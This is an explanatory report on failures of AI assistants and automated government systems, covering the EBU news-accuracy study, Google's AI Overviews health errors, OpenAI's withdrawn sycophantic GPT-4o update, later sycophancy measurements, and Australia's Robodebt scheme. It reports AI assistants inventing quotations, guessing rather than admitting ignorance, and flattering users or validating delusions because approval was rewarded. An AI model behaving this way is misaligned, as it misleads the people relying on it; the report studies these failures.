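| Share of answers with a significant problem | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| With sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% |

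The four assistants had similar figures for accuracy, between 18% and 22%, so Gemini's poor total came mainly from its sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. One answer to Canada's CBC attributed its main points to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations. For example, when asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three "key quotes", but two appeared to be invented and the third was reworded.

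### What the 45% includes

Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers. The 45% figure covers significant problems of any kind, so it can include an answer that is correct in every detail but has links that don't support it. Gemini also raises the total. The other three assistants together had a significant problem in about 34% of their answers.

The wording of the questions may have made sourcing look worse than it is in ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini named the broadcaster in response without finding its articles. Few people would phrase a question that way, so Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems is probably too high for everyday questions. The request is less likely to explain the factual errors.

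The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they want AI companies to pay more attention to how they use journalism. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between products fairer, but it couldn't stop a journalist from being strict with all four. However, project teams checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how many problems the same graders would have found in human-written work such as a newspaper's short explainers.

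Answers to some questions had significant problems far more often than answers to others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Assistants had trouble with stories whose facts had changed, because the web still holds the earlier versions. A month after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The organisers had to set the questions well in advance, which excluded most breaking stories, so assistants may do worse on breaking news than these results suggest.

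Some of the mistakes concerned the law. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither forbids nor permits the practice. Even official chatbots misstate the law, and general assistants can also pick up errors from anywhere on the web.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. When Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they hadn't been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after planning to stay for eight days. The low refusal rate and Gemini's answer fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that the usual tests train models to guess instead of answering "I don't know".

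### Have the answers improved?

The earlier BBC study used answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

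The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round's results look worse. The second round also had fewer questions about breaking news, which should have had the opposite effect. Some real improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

All these figures describe products from the middle of 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind them. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television.

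### Google's AI Overviews and health

The EBU study left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because they often didn't appear for news questions. They do appear for many health questions.

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in 2024. Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* recalls that some early answers told people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, and that Google had to remove many of them. Most people would have recognised those answers as absurd.

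The health answers that the Guardian investigated for its January 2026 reports were harder to recognise as wrong. *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of one of these reports, describes a search for the normal range for liver blood tests. Google's AI overview listed many numbers with little context and took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. If it gave 55 as the upper limit for an enzyme, for example, a woman whose correct limit was 35 would conclude from a result of 45 that she was healthy, and might skip her next appointment. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said that people with serious liver disease can also have normal results, which the overview didn't mention.

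Google removed its AI overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo checked two days after the Guardian's report and found that both searches showed only ordinary results. But when the Guardian typed "lft reference range", an overview still appeared. Removing the overview for one phrase doesn't change the process that produced it, and patients can ask about a blood test in many ways.

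Google said that it doesn't comment on individual removals and that it works on broad improvements when overviews lack context. It left up other answers, about cancer and mental health, that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". In Google's view, these answers linked to reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Its own clinicians had assessed the disputed cases, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*. Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* also disputed the point about expert advice, reporting that the company plays down its warnings that the medical information may be wrong.

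A link to a good hospital's website is a weak defence if the summary leaves out the conditions the hospital stated. Google is also unlikely to learn of this kind of harm, because a patient who wrongly believes she is healthy has no reason to complain. The Guardian found the liver answers by asking specialists to read them. Its reports don't show what share of all health overviews are wrong.

### Nine right answers in ten

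The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. In October 2025, Oumi ran 4,326 searches from OpenAI's SimpleQA test. It repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%.

One AI overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the overview's three sources, a Facebook post had no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. Another overview reported no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's list of members, which includes his name.

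Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. In October they failed to do so for 37% of the correct answers, and in February for 56%. Putting the two measures together gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported:

$$0.85 \times 0.63 \approx 54\% \text{ in October} \qquad 0.91 \times 0.44 \approx 40\% \text{ in February}$$

The answers became more accurate, but fewer of them were fully supported by their own sources. Oumi counted any link that did not completely support the information as unsupportive, so some of the unsupported answers may have lacked support for only a minor detail. Oumi also used an AI system to grade the answers, and that system makes mistakes too.

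Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong information and doesn't reflect what people search for. If some of the test's reference answers are wrong, Oumi will have marked some correct overviews as errors, and the true accuracy could be above 91%. Google's own test found that Gemini 3 without a search engine gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The company says overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

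### From a percentage to a number of wrong answers

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. If every search produced an overview and 9% of the overviews were wrong, there would be about 1.2 billion wrong answers a day. The general formula is

$$\text{wrong answers a day} = \text{searches a day} \times \text{share with an overview} \times \text{share of overviews that are wrong}$$

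Published estimates of the number of wrong answers differ more than twofold because they use different inputs. TechSpot gives 57 million an hour, which matches an error rate of 10% on every search. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives 225 billion a year, which matches an error rate of 9% if half of all searches show an overview. The last two rows below use invented values to show how far the total can fall.

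| Share of searches with an overview | Share of overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.4 billion |
| 100% | 9% | 1.2 billion |
| 50% | 9% | 620 million |
| 20% | 9% | 250 million |
| 20% | 3% | 80 million |

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) also cautions that such totals are hard to pin down. Whether Oumi's 9% error rate applies to real searches matters far more than the size of its sample, since with 4,326 searches chance alone could move the rate by only about one percentage point either way. Many people type the name of a shop or website into Google to get to its site, and such a search may have no factual answer to get wrong. Others ask about fast-moving news or symptoms, where the error rate could be well above 9%.

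The total also counts all errors equally, although a wrong range for a liver test might do harm and a museum opening date that is off by a year does almost none. Errors also cluster, as the gap between 9% and 48% in the EBU study shows for news, so the rate for medical questions could be much higher than an average of 9%.

Despite these doubts, the number of wrong answers is very probably in the tens of millions a day or more. If overviews appear on a fifth of searches, the error rate would have to be under 0.4% for the number to fall below ten million a day.

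### What examples and samples can support

A single false headline proves that a product can fail in a particular way. It often shows how the failure happened, as with the missing warrant in the Netanyahu alert, and gives the company something specific to fix. Apple and Google both acted on examples, although no one had measured an error rate. But people share the mistakes they notice, so a collection of examples will have too many absurd errors and too few plausible ones. It also can't show whether a product is improving. Google receives so many searches that critics could keep finding bad answers even if its error rate fell by 90%.

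Graded samples can show trends and compare products, but they often miss rare but dangerous answers. If one answer in 10,000 were life-threatening, a sample the size of the EBU's would have about a 76% chance of containing none. A sample's results also depend on the choice of questions, which is Google's second objection to Oumi.

That objection is fair when someone multiplies 9% by the total number of Google searches. It is weaker against the rise in unsupported answers, because Oumi used the same test both times. Google has similarly dismissed the examples of manipulated answers as "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That may be true of the hot dog example, but a patient reading a lab report might well search for the normal range of a liver test. The EBU's questions came from real searches, apart from the request to use a particular broadcaster. Google has records of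 what people search for, so it could settle much of the argument by letting outsiders grade a random sample of the overviews it has shown.

Oumi's study did not test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results, as The Decoder pointed out. In one case they clearly would have. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an AI overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death". But web pages are often wrong too, and a reader in a hurry may pick a bad one. A fair test would give the same questions to two groups of people, one with overviews and one without, and compare what they believed afterwards.

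## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update four days later because it had made the model too sycophantic. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with users or flattering them when doing so is untruthful or against the users' interests. An AI assistant can be sycophantic even when it gets every fact right, for example by praising a poor business plan.

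OpenAI published two accounts of the failure within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and attributes the failure mainly to too much attention to short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the checks and the decision to launch. Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a system outage.

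### How approval became a training signal

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

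Engineers usually test many small changes separately and then combine them into one update. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, one of which added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

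OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 8 and the flattering one 5, while the user-approval signal scores them 4 and 9. If *w* is the weight of the main signal, the total is

$$\text{total score} = w \times \text{main score} + (1 - w) \times \text{approval score}$$

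| Weight of the main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

If the weight starts at 80% and two changes each lower it by ten points, the flattering answer beats the frank one only when both changes are made, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

### Why the tests looked good

Before launching a model, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of questions that test abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The April update generally did well on these, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned users who want help causing harm, though some covered subjects such as suicide and health.

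OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this period. Four of them said that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

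The A/B test gave little independent evidence that the update was better for users. OpenAI had just trained the model to produce answers that users liked, so it could expect a good result. A/B tests are normally good evidence, for the same reason as randomised trials, and this one probably measured correctly what users liked.

People also rate an answer before they know its consequences. A user who hears that her café idea is brilliant may press thumbs-up today and lose her savings next year, but her rating stays positive. Frequent use isn't clear evidence of benefit either. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more.

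### What the expert testers noticed

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch. The company says some of them thought the update felt "slightly off", but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so this account doesn't flatly contradict the company's, but it does make "slightly off" sound like an understatement.

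Managers had to choose between good test results and the doubts of a few experts. They launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

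On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets in every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The sepsis model had been on sale for three years before the Michigan study showed how poorly it worked. The fault in the GPT-4o update was easier to spot because it was obvious in single answers, and any of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could post a ridiculous reply online. Milder sycophancy is much harder to notice this way, because an answer that is only a little too kind doesn't look like a malfunction.

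The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than the withdrawn update. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

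Two lawsuits describe how GPT-4o allegedly behaved over longer periods. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that a woman says she urged her former partner in July 2025 to stop using ChatGPT and get professional help. She alleges that he asked ChatGPT instead, and that it certified him as having the highest level of mental health. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder claims ChatGPT validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, although he had repeatedly told it about his medication.

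These are one side's claims. If they are accurate, the first shows serious sycophancy more than two months after the withdrawal, and both concern conversations that lasted weeks or months. A test that scores single replies could easily miss a delusion that grows a little with each exchange.

### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would give more weight to the judgement of expert testers, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

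OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most, because the company released the April update despite a warning. Sycophancy tests also already existed, including one that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed in 2022.

### What developers have measured since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, compares GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o. On a fixed set of realistic messages that could provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. A/B testing remained useful once OpenAI used it to measure sycophancy as well as approval.

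OpenAI gives only the relative drop in sycophantic replies in real use, so a fall of 69% could mean from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The company also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same method then graded the finished model, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to score well by that method, just as the April version had learned to produce replies that users approved of.

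Anthropic has published absolute rates of sycophancy for its assistant, Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 and roughly a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

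Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations that included such pushback. One of them, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic tested it by having it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, but choosing conversations that earlier versions got wrong may also favour the newer model. Another Claude model graded the responses, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

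Sycophancy increased between two versions of xAI's Grok assistant. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) measures it with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. Grok 4 was sycophantic in 7% of cases. Grok 4.1 was sycophantic in 19% when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't, although xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic.

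These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the three companies, because Anthropic's 9% and xAI's 19% measure different behaviour in different situations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* points out that researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different things, from accepting a false claim to siding with a user in a personal conflict.

### A closed gap or a lasting conflict?

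One reading of the April failure is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and largely solved the problem by adding one. The GPT-5 results support this, even allowing for doubts about the size of the improvement. The other reading is that users reward sycophancy, so any company that depends on their approval will keep having a reason to return to it.

There is good evidence that users' approval is a poor guide to whether an answer is good for them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched real Claude conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind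 occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. When the risk was to a user's beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation.

An experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, suggests that a company might lose users' approval by making its assistant franker. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary model with versions instructed to be more accurate or more flattering. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the ordinary model was accurate 59.6% of the time and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

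However, the more flattering versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one. The study's results suggest that a company would lose approval by making the model franker but gain little by making it more flattering. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery made people's work worse. The test was short and used everyday tasks, so it provides little evidence about how flattery affects someone who talks to a chatbot for months during a crisis.

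Commercial pressure at OpenAI continued after the April update. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The second reading seems closer to the truth, though the first is right about OpenAI's missing test. The clearest reason to think so is Grok 4.1, which xAI released even though it scored worse than its predecessor on the company's sycophancy test. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons. They may have preferred it for its style or accuracy, so this doesn't prove that they wanted sycophancy. But OpenAI was in a similar position in April, with good approval figures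 and a warning from another source, although its warning was an impression rather than a test result.

### Checking a developer's account

Outsiders could confirm some of OpenAI's account. Users saw the model change, posted its answers and saw it change back, so the dates and the general nature of the fault aren't in doubt. The admission that managers overrode their own testers is also fairly credible, because it embarrasses the company.

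The explanation of the cause is harder to check. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment in which engineers retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't have the training data or the weights of the reward signals, and they can't see the A/B results either. The public learned about the Slack channel and the effect on daily use only after seven months and dozens of interviews, and those details still come largely from unnamed employees who spoke to reporters.

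Outside researchers can no longer test how much the April version of ChatGPT favoured its users, unless OpenAI gives them access to the model it withdrew. With a model that is still available, anyone can present the same business plan twice, once as their own and once as a rival's, and compare the verdicts. With enough plans, a researcher could estimate how much the assistant favours its user. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who ran similar checks, rewording a question or posing as a different person to see whether the answer changed.

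## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from several hundred thousand current and former welfare recipients through a scheme known as Robodebt. Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015 through a computer system called MiDAS. As far as the public record shows, both systems applied fixed rules, so neither was AI in the sense GPT-4o is. This report includes them because they show how a single error repeats at scale when nobody reviews each case before the computer acts.

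Anyone with a set of payslips and a calculator could find the error in Robodebt, whereas outsiders can't rerun the training that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Several people found the error, but the scheme continued.

### Income averaging

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight gets the full amount, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. Employers reported wages to the tax office but only had to give a total for the financial year.

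The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two records. The system divided the yearly total from the tax office evenly among the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain. Unless the department accepted an explanation, it calculated a debt as if the person had earned the average.

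In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
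| Benefit claimed | None | Full amount |
| Correct reduction in benefit | Not applicable | A$0 |
| Reduction based on the average | Not applicable | A$425 |

The last figure, and the total debt, come from

$$0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 425 \qquad\qquad 425 \times 13 = 5525$$

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the system computes a debt of A$5,525. The department added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring hers to about A$6,078.

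Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had a similar history. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The system spread her wages over the whole year.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few welfare recipients do. An expert who analysed government data for the later public inquiry reported in The Conversation that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The share was around 5% for the main unemployment and student benefits and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than A$200. The data came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, so the government could have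 done a similar calculation before the launch.

### From 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and testimony, reported that the comparison with tax records was an old practice (overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Before the scheme, staff each year picked the roughly 20,000 files most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more exact pay records.

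Under Robodebt, the department stopped checking with employers and treated the tax office figure as sufficient grounds for a debt. It planned to apply this method to about 867,000 mismatches from three financial years. Once the online system was in full operation in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of cases staff had previously reviewed in a year.

The government expected large savings because it assumed that each of the hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a debt. But the woman in the example has a mismatch and no debt. The files staff had already reviewed had probably also yielded most of the money people really owed for those years.

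The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and told its officers to send callers back to the website.

### The reversed burden of proof

The department used to gather evidence of a debt before it demanded payment. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful.

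Many people never looked for payslips, because the first letter went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. For those who didn't, the system averaged their income and created a debt.

Replying could also lead to a false debt. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. The woman in the example might well have confirmed the total of A$26,000, since it was correct. The system would then have averaged that amount and sent her a bill. The department did not warn people that it would use their answer this way.

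By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of everyone who had been through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so people who were sure their debt was wrong had trouble saying why. The department took repayments out of current benefits, used debt collectors, and could seize tax refunds.

The online system also had more ordinary software faults. For example, if it failed to match an employer's name in the two records, it could count the same wages twice. Better testing would have caught many of these faults, but even perfect testing would not have stopped the system from averaging people's income.

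### Lawyers, the Ombudsman and the tribunal

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out its main problem. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. A paper for ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The submission that Cabinet approved the next month left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

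By January 2017, Australian media were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began an inquiry. The Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 document and claimed that the plan had changed since then because people could now correct the income figures, although the plan had always included that opportunity.

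In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems with the system but accepted that its rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report against all critics, which left the scheme better protected than before. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but the Department of Human Services persuaded the office to leave it out of the next report.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Some of its members cancelled debts because an average does not prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied in each of these cases but kept averaging other recipients' income.

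The government could have challenged the rulings at the tribunal's second level, but those cases would have become public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions on these debts, so by not appealing, the government avoided publicity and the risk of a more authoritative defeat. The official in charge of the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). According to a Federal Court judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

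In August 2018, a private law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had it finalised and didn't act on it.

Two court cases finally forced the government to stop creating debts from averages alone. In the first, it recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case, Amato's, in November 2019 and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. The responsible minister announced the policy change that month.

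### What Robodebt cost

The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The minister later put the number of victims at 433,000 (The New Daily, 2023), which makes the average debt about A$4,000. In 2020, the government agreed to refund the A$746 million it had collected from 381,000 people. It also cancelled the unpaid debts.

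These totals measure how much the government demanded unlawfully, which may include money people did owe. Some people had been overpaid, and their payslips might have confirmed part of the debt. The government cancelled averaged debts instead of recalculating them all, so there is no error rate for Robodebt.

The scheme also lost money. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the planned savings as A$4.7 billion and the actual savings as A$406 million. Running the scheme and winding it back cost A$971 million, leaving the government with a loss of about A$565 million before compensation.

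In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and criticised the oversight bodies that had failed to stop it. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry also found Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides.

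Victims had started a class action in 2019. The Federal Court of Australia (2021) approved the first settlement, which paid about A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. SBS News journalist Aidone cites official data showing that about 45% of recipients got less than A$100.

The victims' lawyers appealed this settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for a share, SBS News reports, so the average payment would be about A$3,800. A planned law would exempt these payments from tax, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

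### Corruption findings without prosecutions

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the anti-corruption body declined to investigate in June 2024 because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. A former High Court judge then reconsidered the matter and decided that an investigation was in the public interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

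The National Anti-Corruption Commission ended its investigation in March 2026 and found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the development of the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister.

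Neither official will face prosecution as a result. The findings rest on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court applies. The investigation did produce important new evidence, despite the earlier prediction, but prosecutors can't use key admissions from it in criminal proceedings. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) quotes one victim calling the outcome "grossly disappointing". Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from the victim's bank account without warning.

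### Australian law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, departments would have to explain in plain language where they use automation, give people a clear way to seek a review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems.

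Access to the rules might have made a difference. In 2017, the expert who later analysed the income data wrote about averaging, but thought Centrelink couldn't possibly be doing it.

Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek say in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. It has since changed how departments prepare budget proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. Public consultation on the framework for automated decisions ended in January 2025, but the government has not announced when it will publish a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report in the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức.

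In September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the grounds, and guarantee a right to request a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill when the news agency published its report.

The same report describes a tool that the government currently uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, says that the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct its results. If this critic's account is accurate, the government has again left staff unable to fix errors they can see.

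### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in 2013. The state wanted the system to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

MiDAS searched for cases where a claimant's information didn't match the employer's. A mismatch can be innocent. For example, an employer may enter the wrong leaving date, or record a payment in the week the work was done while the worker reports it in the week the money arrived. To establish fraud, someone has to find out whether the claimant deceived the agency on purpose.

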